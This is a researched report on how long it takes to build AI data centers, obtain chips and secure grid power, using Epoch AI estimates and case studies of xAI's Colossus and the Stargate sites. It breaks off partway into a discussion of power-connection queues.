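# Construction lead times for AI data centers and semiconductor fabs

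## What has to be built, and what a lead time measures

Companies train and run advanced AI systems in AI data centers, large buildings that house specialized chips, often hundreds of thousands of them at one site. The chips come from semiconductor fabs, factories that make circuits on discs of silicon. Data centers take months or years to build, and fabs take years. These lead times help determine how soon a state that has the means to run advanced AI, but not the machines, could have the machines running.

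A lead time is the time from a stated start (a decision, an order, groundbreaking) to a stated finish (delivery, first operation, full output). A state's latent capacity is the money, industry, energy, skills and access to suppliers with which it could build AI computing power it does not yet have. Its fielded capacity is the AI chips that are installed, powered, networked and usable now. Conversion time is the time the state needs to turn latent capacity into a given amount of fielded capacity, or into a trained or running model.

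Nuclear strategists have long dealt with a gap of this kind. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann separates countries with assembled bombs from countries that have only the technology to make one, and so could carry out a nuclear threat only after a delay. The delay is hard to estimate. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could build a crude device within a year, while Fuhrmann notes that other analysts put it at two years, or at less than six months. In August 1990, after spending much of a decade on its nuclear infrastructure, Iraq began a crash program to have a weapon by April 1991. It had none when the Gulf War ended in February, so nobody knows how late the weapon would have been.

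Writers on AI governance have borrowed the nuclear term "breakout time". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives its original meaning as the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses it for the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, probably in breach of an agreement. Conversion time is more neutral because it doesn't assume an agreement or a breach. It also has no fixed endpoint comparable to a single bomb. A thousand chips and a million chips both count as "AI computing power", so a conversion time means little unless it specifies an amount.

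How much a state has to build depends on what it wants. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a determined state can always build last year's model, because any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. This argument addresses cost but not construction time, and even last year's model needs chips installed in a data center with power.

### From lithography machine to model

The chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The newest ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and the older ones deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain. Printing is slow because circuits have many layers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast with a long chapter on chip supply, estimates that each advanced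 wafer needs about 20 EUV passes. A machine that handles 160 wafers an hour can therefore complete the passes for only about 60,000 wafers a year.

A fab puts these machines to work alongside many others that coat, etch and inspect. Blank silicon discs go in, and wafers come out carrying dozens of usable AI processor dies each. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processor wafers, on the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI.)

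To become an AI chip, a processor die must be joined to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. A packaging failure can ruin both the die and the memory.

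Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, both named in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), build the chips into servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls this stage of the supply chain much harder to trace than the rest because it involves so many parts and suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard GB200 rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 processors and uses more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as an ordinary data center rack.

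The powered hall keeps thousands of such racks running. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Fit-out is the work of turning a finished shell into a running facility by installing power, cooling, racks and network equipment. Operators must finish fit-out before they can train a model (run the long computation that produces it) or serve one (use it to answer users' requests).

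How much of this a state has to build depends on what it can buy. A state that can buy finished racks from abroad only has to provide the hall and the power. If suppliers refuse to sell to it, it must also develop its own packaging and memory production, then fabs, and in the worst case lithography machines. Access to suppliers is therefore as much a part of latent capacity as money is.

### Megawatts, chips and dollars

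Analysts measure a data center's power in three ways: by the rated power of its chips, by its IT power, and by the power of the whole facility. IT power is the electric power available to the computing equipment, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database uses a default ratio of peak facility power to IT power of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. In a GB200 installation, IT power is 1.74 times the chips' rated power because it also supplies the surrounding processors, memory and network gear.

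Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch calculates this by dividing a site's theoretical peak in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hall full of newer, faster chips therefore has a higher H100e count than its actual number of chips.

Epoch puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to the facility, land and utility works.

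Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. In its late-2026 figures, Epoch AI estimates that the site has 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, or about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. At Epoch's standard cost, the site comes to about $31 billion, or roughly $31,000 per H100e. The number of H100e per megawatt depends heavily on the chips. Amazon, which deploys its own Trainium chips, has 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle but only 818,000 H100e, or about 790 per megawatt. At these two rates, 100,000 H100e (about what xAI used to train Grok 4) would need some 80 to 130 megawatts and cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

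These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for Abilene would mean a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. The cost per gigawatt is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put it at $44 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported estimates of about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia; Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to future generations of chips. The figure also depends on which power is counted. Epoch's drops to about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, since some of that power never reaches a server.

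A state in a hurry might well pay more than any of these. Epoch AI's companion model of a data center's yearly cost assumes a typical US site on grid power, and Epoch AI notes that generating electricity on site would probably raise the cost of the facility.

### What the calendar hides

The same schedule can yield very different lead times. In a hypothetical project, a state decides to build one hall with 600 racks, and three strands of work begin that day.

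| Strand | Steps | Done in month | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 4 months of design and permits, 8 of construction | 12 | 12 months |
| Power | 6 months of studies and approvals, 18 to build the connection | 24 | none |
| Racks | 6 months until the first arrives, then 75 a month for 8 months | 14 | 10 months |

When all three are done, crews need another 3 months to install, connect and test the racks. The hall runs in month 27.

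The lead time depends on which events mark the start and finish. The project took 27 months from the decision, or 23 months from groundbreaking in month 4. Counted from the installation of the first rack, the data center could truthfully be announced as "built in three months". If "operational" means that the site has electricity, the hall was operational in month 24, before any chips were working.

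Companies define "operational" differently, Epoch AI warns in its data on construction speed. Some give the date when a site first draws power, and others the date when its computing clusters first come online. The 122 days that xAI reportedly needed for its first Colossus cluster are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which events started and ended the count. Epoch counts from visible land clearing or construction to the first sign of live electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power in place. Where the evidence is thin, it assumes 150 days from finished roof to first operation, and longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. That is a sensible convention, but it means that some "measured" build times include five months of assumption. Satellite images also don't show the earlier months spent choosing the site, buying it and applying for power, which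 a state starting from nothing would need to count too.

The table also shows why some money buys no time. Steps that must follow one another are serial, and steps that can go on side by side are parallel. The critical path is the longest chain of serial steps, and it sets the earliest finish of the whole project:

finish = max(12, 24, 14) + 3 = 27 months

If the state pays for night shifts that halve the 8 months of construction, the building is ready in month 8 instead of month 12, but it then waits 16 months for power instead of 12, and the hall still starts running in month 27. Halving the 18 months of work on the power connection brings power in month 15, and the hall starts running in month 18, 9 months sooner. Halving the connection work again, to 4.5 months, saves only one more month, because the project is then waiting for racks, which have replaced the power connection on the critical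 path.

Speeding up one step does not shorten the whole process by the same factor. In chip design, for example, Synopsys, which sells design software, claims that AI agents sped up one early stage as much as 50 times. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites this claim but cautions that such vendor figures do not measure an equivalent reduction in the time to deliver a chip, which must still go through verification, fabrication and testing.

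A rich state running a large program can train technicians, pour concrete and build power plants at the same time. According to the 2023 forecast, much of the work of expanding chip supply can be done in parallel like this, but tools needed to build other tools have to be made first. A fab cannot print wafers before its lithography machines arrive, and ASML cannot ship a machine before its suppliers have made the parts.

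### One soon, a thousand later

In the invented project the first rack arrives in month 6 and the last in month 14. The gap between them comes from throughput, which is how much a supplier delivers per month or year, as distinct from how long one order takes. For a steady supplier the arithmetic is simple:

last delivery = wait for the first unit + (number ordered ÷ deliveries per month)

For 600 racks that gives 6 + 600/75 = 14 months. If the state orders 6,000 instead, the first rack still arrives in month 6, but the last arrives in month 86. Racks, which had ten months of slack, are now the critical path, and the power line that previously set the finish date hardly matters. Doubling the supplier's output would bring the finish forward by 40 months, while halving the wait for the first rack would bring it forward by only 3.

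At TSMC, packaging a chip takes much less time than expanding packaging capacity. Epoch assumes that a chip takes about eight weeks from entering packaging to shipment, with a range of six to ten. Analysts put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That roughly fivefold increase took two years, and a planner could not have predicted it from the packaging time alone.

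The 2023 forecast describes how lead times grow with the number of GPUs needed, using numbers it labels illustrative. Getting ten GPUs takes seconds, because a cloud company already has them installed. Getting a thousand takes weeks to months, and getting 100,000 takes months to years, because Nvidia has to get more manufacturing capacity from TSMC. Getting ten million takes three to five years, because new fabs have to be built. The quantities are now dated, since Epoch credits a single site, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100e. But demand is still met first from stock on hand, then from the spare output of existing factories, and then from new factories.

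Queues also lengthen lead times, because a supplier with more orders than it can fill serves the backlog first. In late 2022, toward the end of the shortage that had idled car plants around the world, lead times for some chips still exceeded 100 weeks, most of which was spent waiting in the queue.

A state can try to get AI chips sooner by outbidding existing customers for manufacturing capacity, but its chances depend on who those customers are. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. A rich newcomer could therefore outbid phone and laptop makers for processor wafers, though Epoch expects the share available from them to shrink as the next AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. High-bandwidth memory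 would be harder to get. Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines. Until those lines run, nearly every stack of memory that a newcomer obtained would otherwise have gone into someone else's AI chips.

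## How long large AI data centers have taken to build

Data center owners seldom publish both the start and finish dates of construction, so outsiders have difficulty working out how long a build took. SynMax points out in *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* that the US government has had monthly baseline data on power generation since 2015 but has nothing comparable for data centers. SynMax sells satellite-based forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the lack of public data. Epoch AI's estimates of construction dates fill part of the gap.

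### Dating a building from orbit

Epoch AI relied mainly on company announcements and press reports for its older records of computing clusters. In its Frontier Data Centers Hub, it checks such claims against satellite images and permits. The hub started with 13 US sites, and Epoch AI now covers 99, including some outside the US.

Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting. High-resolution images, which show individual machines, come irregularly, and Epoch AI has to buy or commission them from operators such as Vantor and Airbus. *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI's dated logs of the two sites with the most computing capacity, list only five high-resolution images each. Epoch AI may therefore record an event weeks late if it happens between two images.

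The roof hides the chips, so analysts look at the cooling equipment on and around the building. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the servers can draw. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's model uses the number and diameter of the fans and the footprint of each cooling unit. Photographs don't show fan speed, so the real cooling capacity can be twice the estimate or half of it. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly exact in the two cases where it knew the true capacity, and within a factor of 1.5 where it had other data to compare them with, such as a chip count.

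That is encouraging, but there are only two cases. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work, because Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Some sites are harder to assess from images, such as Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, which mixes weatherproof tents, rented space in shared facilities and ordinary Meta buildings. Epoch had to add land-use maps and gas turbine permits to its usual images of cooling equipment, according to its explanation quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

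Epoch AI's study of construction speed dates the start of construction, first operation, and the point at which total facility power reaches one gigawatt. The start date can be about a week late if clouds hide the first land clearing. The gigawatt date comes from permits and occasional images, so a campus may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when Epoch first finds it above one.

Building 4 at Abilene seems to have taken longer to go from finished roof to first operation than the 150 days Epoch AI assumes by default. Its roof was complete by September 26, 2025, and Epoch estimates that it began operating on May 23, 2026, at least 239 days later. This is one building, and its operation date is an estimate, but it suggests that 150 days is optimistic for a large liquid-cooled hall when several more are being built beside it.

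The date when a data center reaches a gigawatt depends on whether the figure counts the power of the whole facility or only that of its IT equipment. In May 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, gave Epoch's figure for the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, as 1.1 gigawatts. That fits the 910 megawatts of IT power that Epoch then credited to the site, multiplied by 1.2, its usual ratio of facility power to IT power for giant cloud companies. On October 19 Epoch raised the IT power to 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database. The campus had therefore passed a gigawatt of facility power by May, but it passed a gigawatt of IT power only in October.

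### From empty site to running racks

The builder first has to find a site. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in March 2025 for Colossus 2, its second large cluster in Memphis, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, records a price of almost $80 million. That is about 0.2% of the data center's cost as of June 2026, which Epoch AI estimates at $35.8 billion. A builder with this much money can afford to overpay for a good building. Epoch saw land clearing next to the warehouse on February 28, so it measures construction time from about the date of the purchase.

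Builders then put up the shell, which consists of the foundations, steel, walls and roof. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for a shell in most US markets. AI companies have built faster. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe began clearing land for the first two buildings on May 31, 2024. Thirteen months later, Epoch AI found Building 1 close to finished, with its chillers in place.

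During fit-out, electricians and pipefitters install the power and cooling inside the shell. Racks can start arriving before this work is finished. Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, although the interior work on Building 1 was not due to finish until September. The building needed about 50,000 processors, or roughly 700 racks of 72 each. Epoch thinks three months was enough to install them and estimates that Building 1 was fully operational on September 26.

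Large AI data centers also need a lot of cabling. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes a visit to xAI's first Memphis cluster. Supermicro, which supplied about half the racks, paid for the visit. Each server held eight processors and needed nine fast network links, and technicians cut every fiber to length, attached its connectors and labeled it. At that rate, 100,000 processors require 12,500 servers and 112,500 links, not counting the cables between network switches. Eight racks formed a 512-processor cluster, and each of the site's four halls held 25,000 processors, so crews could repeat the same job in many places at once.

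Commissioning, the testing of the whole installation under load, reveals faults that don't appear in a single rack. At Colossus 1, engineers discovered that power demand swung within milliseconds as the processors computed together and then exchanged results. This strained the equipment, so the team put large Tesla batteries between the supply and the servers. Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter after opening because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by *The Information* relayed in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* by Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. Build times that end at "first operational" don't include this downtime.

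### The timelines

In the table, "days" is the number of days from the first visible work to the milestone, except for Colossus 1, which uses the company's own count because no other exists. The megawatt figures are Epoch's estimates of IT power for the whole site on the milestone date.

| Site and milestone | Count starts | Milestone date | Days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 100,000 processors | About May 2, 2024, counting back | Labor Day weekend, 2024 | 122 | Company claim |
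| Colossus 1, doubled to 200,000 | Completion of first 100,000 | About December 2024, counting forward | 92 | Company claim |
| Colossus 2, first cluster, 239 MW | Feb. 28, 2025 | Oct. 19, 2025 | 233 | Images and company filing |
| Colossus 2, 490 MW | Feb. 28, 2025 | Apr. 6, 2026 | 402 | Images and company filing |
| Colossus 2, 946 MW | Feb. 28, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 472 | Images and company filing |
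| Abilene, Building 1, 103 MW | May 31, 2024 | Sept. 26, 2025 | 483 | Images and company statements |
| Abilene, four buildings, 412 MW | May 31, 2024 | May 23, 2026 | 722 | Estimate from images |
| Abilene, six buildings, 618 MW | May 31, 2024 | Sept. 10, 2026 | 832 | Oracle statement |
| Abilene, all eight buildings, 824 MW | May 31, 2024 | Nov. 1, 2026 | 884 | Estimate by analogy |
| Shackelford, Building 1, 140 MW | Aug. 1, 2025 | Aug. 15, 2027 | 744 | Projection from state filing |
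| Shackelford, all ten buildings, 1,400 MW | Aug. 1, 2025 | Nov. 11, 2028 | 1,198 | Projection from state filings |

Epoch AI's entries for the Abilene campus combine a report from Oracle with Epoch AI's own estimate. On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to the customer. Epoch AI entered that figure in its database on October 28. On November 1 it added the last two buildings, for which Oracle had given no date. It reasoned that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and that Building 3 had then needed about seven more months. Epoch AI has since put Building 3's opening in late May, which makes it eight months rather than seven. By the same comparison, Building 8 would open in mid-November, and the whole campus would have taken about 900 days.

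Abilene is probably the better guide for a state that has to build on undeveloped land. SpaceX's investor prospectus, the *S-1/A*, cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a new 100-megawatt data center online on an undeveloped site. (SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026.) Crusoe and Oracle needed 16 months for Abilene's first building, which has a capacity of 103 megawatts. Cleanview counts only 12 months, the fastest it has measured, so it evidently starts counting some months after land clearing began.

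Once the first building is running, the useful measure is the capacity added each month. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 added about 90 megawatts of IT power a month between October 2025 and June 2026. Abilene added about 55 megawatts a month from its first building to its last. At these rates, each additional gigawatt at one site would take about 11 to 18 months. A campus with twice the capacity need not take twice as long, because the months spent on the first building do not recur. A state could also build at several sites at once if it had enough crews, equipment and chips for all of them.

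Other US sites have been slower. At Meta's campus in New Albany, the first five buildings took two to three years, according to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Meta then turned to tents of about 125,000 square feet each and allowed a year for them. It began five between April and June, and satellite images soon showed all five standing. Each tent still needs the same racks, power and cooling as a concrete building before it can operate. Epoch puts the whole campus's IT power at 676 megawatts in late 2026.

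GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (January 2026) gave a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation for Epoch's sites. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took less than eight months, well below that range. The range most likely measures the time to reach a gigawatt, Epoch's third milestone, rather than the time to the first working chips. Colossus 2 took at most 472 days to reach a gigawatt, which its facility power passed between the April and June images.

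### Ninety-one days or 233

SpaceX reports much shorter build times for the same site. In its prospectus, the company says that xAI brought the first cluster of Colossus 2 online in 91 days and the second in 64. The first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and drew about 210 megawatts, and the second had 110,000 of the newer GB300 and drew 220 megawatts. By Epoch's dates, 233 days passed between land clearing and the first cluster, and another 169 before the second.

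Most of the difference in the first case must come from the starting point, which SpaceX does not give alongside the 91 days. If the cluster came online on October 19, the date of Epoch AI's image, the 91 days began on July 20, almost five months after the land clearing. The cluster may have come online somewhat earlier, but on September 8 Epoch AI found that the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were not fully connected, and without them the site probably couldn't have run all its chips. That puts the start of the 91 days between about June 9 and July 20, when xAI had already owned the warehouse for months. The count therefore probably covers installing the racks and the last of the power and cooling, but not the purchase or the early site work.

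In September 2025 Bisnow, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported 200 megawatts "up and running" at Colossus 2. Epoch's image of September 8 shows 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. It doesn't show whether the site had enough electricity to run all the chips those chillers could cool, and it may not have had enough, because the turbines were still partly unconnected.

The second cluster is harder to date, and the error here may be in the satellite record. Counting 64 days forward from October 19 gives December 22, 2025, but Epoch counts the cluster only from its image of April 6, 2026. SpaceX also reports nameplate compute draw, which is the number of installed processors multiplied by the rated power of each. It was 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 0.8 at the end of 2025 and 1.0 at the end of March 2026. Colossus 1 accounted for about 0.3 gigawatts and the first cluster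 of Colossus 2 for 0.2, so the December 2025 total adds up only if xAI had already installed most or all of the second cluster.

Installed chips may not be running, and SpaceX states that its measure does not show actual power consumption. On January 13 Epoch saw a new array of cooling fans that was nearly complete but that it judged was not yet in use, so the processors may have been idle until the array was ready. But Epoch also saw that xAI had added chillers, batteries and turbines since October, which may have been enough to start the second cluster without the new array. On this evidence, 64 days is credible for installing 110,000 processors in a building that already had crews and a working cluster, but it is less certain that all of them were running on day 64.

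The year-end figure lends some support to xAI's account of Colossus 1. Fortune (2024) reported that the cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend and quoted Elon Musk, xAI's founder, as saying that it took 122 days "from start to finish". xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* adds that the company doubled the cluster to 200,000 processors in another 92 days, which would have ended in early December 2024, though it gives 180,000 elsewhere on the page. By SpaceX's figures, 100,000 processors draw about 130 megawatts, so a company total that rounds to 0.3 gigawatts implies that at least 190,000 were in place by December 31. That total doesn't show when the 122 days began.

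Epoch's satellite-based estimates also depend partly on company records. Its entry for the first cluster, 239 megawatts of IT power, starts from SpaceX's figure of 210 megawatts of server power, with cooling equipment and posts by Musk as a check. Its figure of 946 megawatts for June 2026 assumes that xAI had completed the expansion it announced in the prospectus. Epoch's count of cooling equipment implied about 850 megawatts of IT power, and its count of generators about 900. Both are well within the method's error of 946, but the images alone support a figure near 900 better than 946.

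Later figures agree fairly well. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power, which means about 1,090 megawatts for the servers at the ratio Epoch uses for this site. Adding about 300 megawatts for Colossus 1 gives 1.4 gigawatts, which matches the total in SpaceX's quarterly report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch may have consulted that report when it revised its estimate.

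### What the fast builders already had

*xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the first Colossus as "erected from scratch in 122 days", but xAI put the new computing cluster into a former Electrolux appliance factory. SpaceX itself writes of reusing the shell. Colossus 2 began in a warehouse. In both cases xAI skipped most of the stage that Lovely puts at 18 to 24 months, so SpaceX's comparison with a new building on open land favors xAI.

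Old buildings and power supply both contributed to xAI's 250-day lead over Abilene in getting a first hall working. xAI brought in gas turbines at both its sites instead of waiting for a full grid connection. According to Lockwood, the grid was supplying just 8 megawatts to Colossus 1 in July 2024. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, in place since 2022.

Both builders also worked on many parts of their projects at once. About six months after the land clearing at Colossus 2, one image showed a connected battery plant, the 121 chillers and several turbines in place. At Abilene, Crusoe staggered work on the buildings, so a crew that finished its part of one could move to the next. On September 26, 2025, Building 1 was in operation, trucks still surrounded Building 2, workers had installed some of the chillers for Building 3, and Building 4 had its roof.

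Parallel work takes many people. Kennedy attributes the speed of Colossus 1 to a "surge of experts" from several suppliers who worked together on the installation. Lockwood notes that Nvidia, which says it built the cluster with xAI, reported 19 days from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. The building, power and network must therefore have been ready for the first racks when they arrived. Installing all 100,000 processors may have taken longer than 19 days, because training can begin on part of a cluster.

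Fast construction helps only if chips are available. When xAI was fitting out Colossus 2 in September 2025, Nvidia had already allocated processors to it, although xAI had yet to raise the money to pay for them, Bisnow reported. Customers usually have to secure the money first, and few could expect the same treatment. The allocation let xAI plan the whole project around delivery dates, whereas a builder without one could finish a hall in eight months and have no processors to install.

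A state that wanted to copy the Memphis builds would have only some of these advantages. Large empty industrial buildings are common in any country with a manufacturing past, and a government can requisition them. Only some of these buildings would be suitable, because a hall full of liquid-cooled racks needs strong floors, outdoor space for cooling equipment, and a gas main or substation nearby. The state would also have electricians and pipefitters, though most will never have worked on a rack that uses 100 kilowatts. A similar place in Nvidia's queue and help from its engineers would depend on a foreign company and its government.

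Experience is the hardest advantage to measure. SpaceX presents the counts of 122, 91 and 64 days as evidence that xAI learned to build faster. Learning surely explains some of the drop, but each count also had an easier starting point than the one before. The second cluster at Colossus 2 went into a site that already had roads, pipes, control rooms and crews.

xAI built Colossus 1 quickly, but The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* relays a Bloomberg report that the site was not uniform enough to form part of a larger training cluster. Lockwood had already noted rumors that the four halls were not meant to run as one system. SpaceX later rented computing capacity there to Anthropic. The lack of uniformity hardly matters to a customer who wants to answer users' requests, because each request needs only a small group of chips. But 100,000 processors in four poorly matched halls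 could be much less useful to a state that wants one very large training run than the same number in a uniform cluster.

### Late, smaller and cancelled projects

Any list of famous data centers overrepresents the ones that went well. SynMax warns that developers file permits for projects they never start building, and announce dates that they miss by years. SynMax has a product to sell, but the Stargate program, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, shows a milder version of the same problem.

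The later buildings at Abilene fell behind schedule, according to Cleanview. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) still projected completion in the third quarter of the year, but the last two buildings missed that deadline. OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand the site from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of facility power and put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project with the same developer. When one customer cancels, another can thus take over a partly prepared site sooner than it could prepare its own. A government could deliberately do the same by taking over projects already under way.

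Shackelford, a second Stargate campus 20 kilometers from Abilene, has had a more ordinary delay. Its developer, Vantage, had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. By July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* was using a Texas state filing that gives February 15, 2027, as the end of construction. Epoch adds six months for installation and commissioning and expects the building to start operating in August 2027, two years after land clearing. That is 1.5 times as long as the first building at Abilene took, although both buildings have the same user and chip owner.

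Five other Stargate sites had no computing capacity in April 2026. Epoch projects that four of them, in New Mexico, Texas, Wisconsin and Michigan, will be completed in the last quarter of 2028, 2.75 to 3.25 years after construction began. They range from 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts of facility power. The shared date suggests a common planning assumption more than separate schedules, and all four are at an early enough stage that they could still be delayed. The fifth site, in Lordstown, Ohio, had some cleared land but no visible large-scale data center construction, and Epoch gives no completion date for it. The town has since banned future data centers. The Michigan project also faces local opposition.

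xAI, the fastest builder, took about twice as long as outside analysts had expected to expand Colossus 2 from its first cluster to a gigawatt. According to Bisnow, SemiAnalysis thought in September 2025 that the site could reach a gigawatt about three months later. In mid-January 2026, Epoch still credited the site with only its first cluster, which had 239 megawatts of IT power. The site did not reach a gigawatt until spring 2026, even by the broader measure of facility power, although xAI had the building, the money was coming, and Nvidia had set aside the chips.

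## How long it takes to get electric power to a site

In much of the United States, getting electricity to a data center now takes longer than building it. The time from requesting electricity at a site to receiving it, called time to power, was 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Lovely. It has since grown to four years or more, because AI companies want far more power at each site and grid operators can't keep up with the requests. xAI avoided most of the wait in Memphis by generating power from gas near its data halls. A state that wanted to do the same would need turbines, but other customers have already reserved most of the turbines that factories will make in the coming years.

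### From request to live connection

The developer first asks the local utility to supply a certain number of megawatts to the site by a certain date, and usually pays a deposit.

The utility then carries out a load study. Engineers add the new site to a computer model of the grid and check which lines and transformers would overload in the worst hours, such as a hot afternoon when a major line has failed. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, estimates that one megawatt can power about 250 homes in extreme weather, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus uses as much power as 250,000 homes, all at one point on the grid. The studies also depend on one another, so when a developer near the front of the queue drops out, engineers may have to redo the work for everyone behind.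 ERCOT plans to assess a first group of large projects together, which it calls Batch Zero.

If the study finds overloads, the utility has to plan network upgrades, get regulators to approve them, order the equipment and build them. This can take years, since a new high-voltage line may cross the land of hundreds of owners. The site also needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the long-distance lines to a level the campus can distribute. Finally, the utility tests the protective equipment and energizes the connection. It may do this in stages, for example by supplying the first 100 megawatts before a distant line is ready to carry the rest.

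Some of these steps can overlap. A utility can order a transformer while its engineers are still working on the study, at the risk of buying one it can't use. A commercial utility may hesitate because regulators might not let it charge customers for an unused transformer. A government in a hurry could accept that expense. Building the hall first and hoping that power arrives in time would be riskier. Lovely advises contractors to confirm a signed commitment from the utility, with a delivery date, before they develop the design.

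### Where the four-year figure comes from

Lovely gives four years as the average US wait and credits the figure to JLL, a property company that advises data center builders. But JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* gives an average of more than four years for "primary data center markets", the largest and busiest ones. The national figure probably comes from an earlier JLL report, which Energy Central's *Data centers could tally $1T in new builds by 2030* summarized as an average US wait of four years.

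JLL's competitor CBRE gives a lower range of two to four years in core US markets, according to Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*. Lovely reports an average of seven years for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. These are industry figures, and JLL and CBRE both earn money by helping clients find sites with power. Still, the figures agree well enough to suggest two to four years for a large connection in a busy US market, and longer in the most crowded places. A state that could build anywhere on its territory would look for somewhere less crowded, as private builders already do. Facilities Dive reports that JLL expects power to matter more than location or cost in choosing sites.

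Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that more than 2,060 gigawatts of power plants and storage were seeking a grid connection at the end of 2025, as Lovely reports. This figure is often cited in discussions of power for data centers, but it doesn't include data centers waiting to draw power from the grid, which are in a separate queue. The two queues are related, because a utility short of generation can't promise power to a new campus, but the length of the data center queue can't be inferred from the 2,060 gigawatts.

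Customers have also requested power for many more data centers than anyone will build. By late July 2026, large users had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand on the Texas grid, and data centers accounted for about 90% of that. JLL expects the world to add almost 100 gigawatts of data centers between 2026 and 2030. At Epoch AI's cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the data centers in the Texas requests would cost about $13 trillion. Developers ask for power in several places and build in one, or ask before they have a customer. Utilities have responded by requiring larger deposits and minimum contracts, but speculative projects take up engineers' time and delay serious ones until they drop out.

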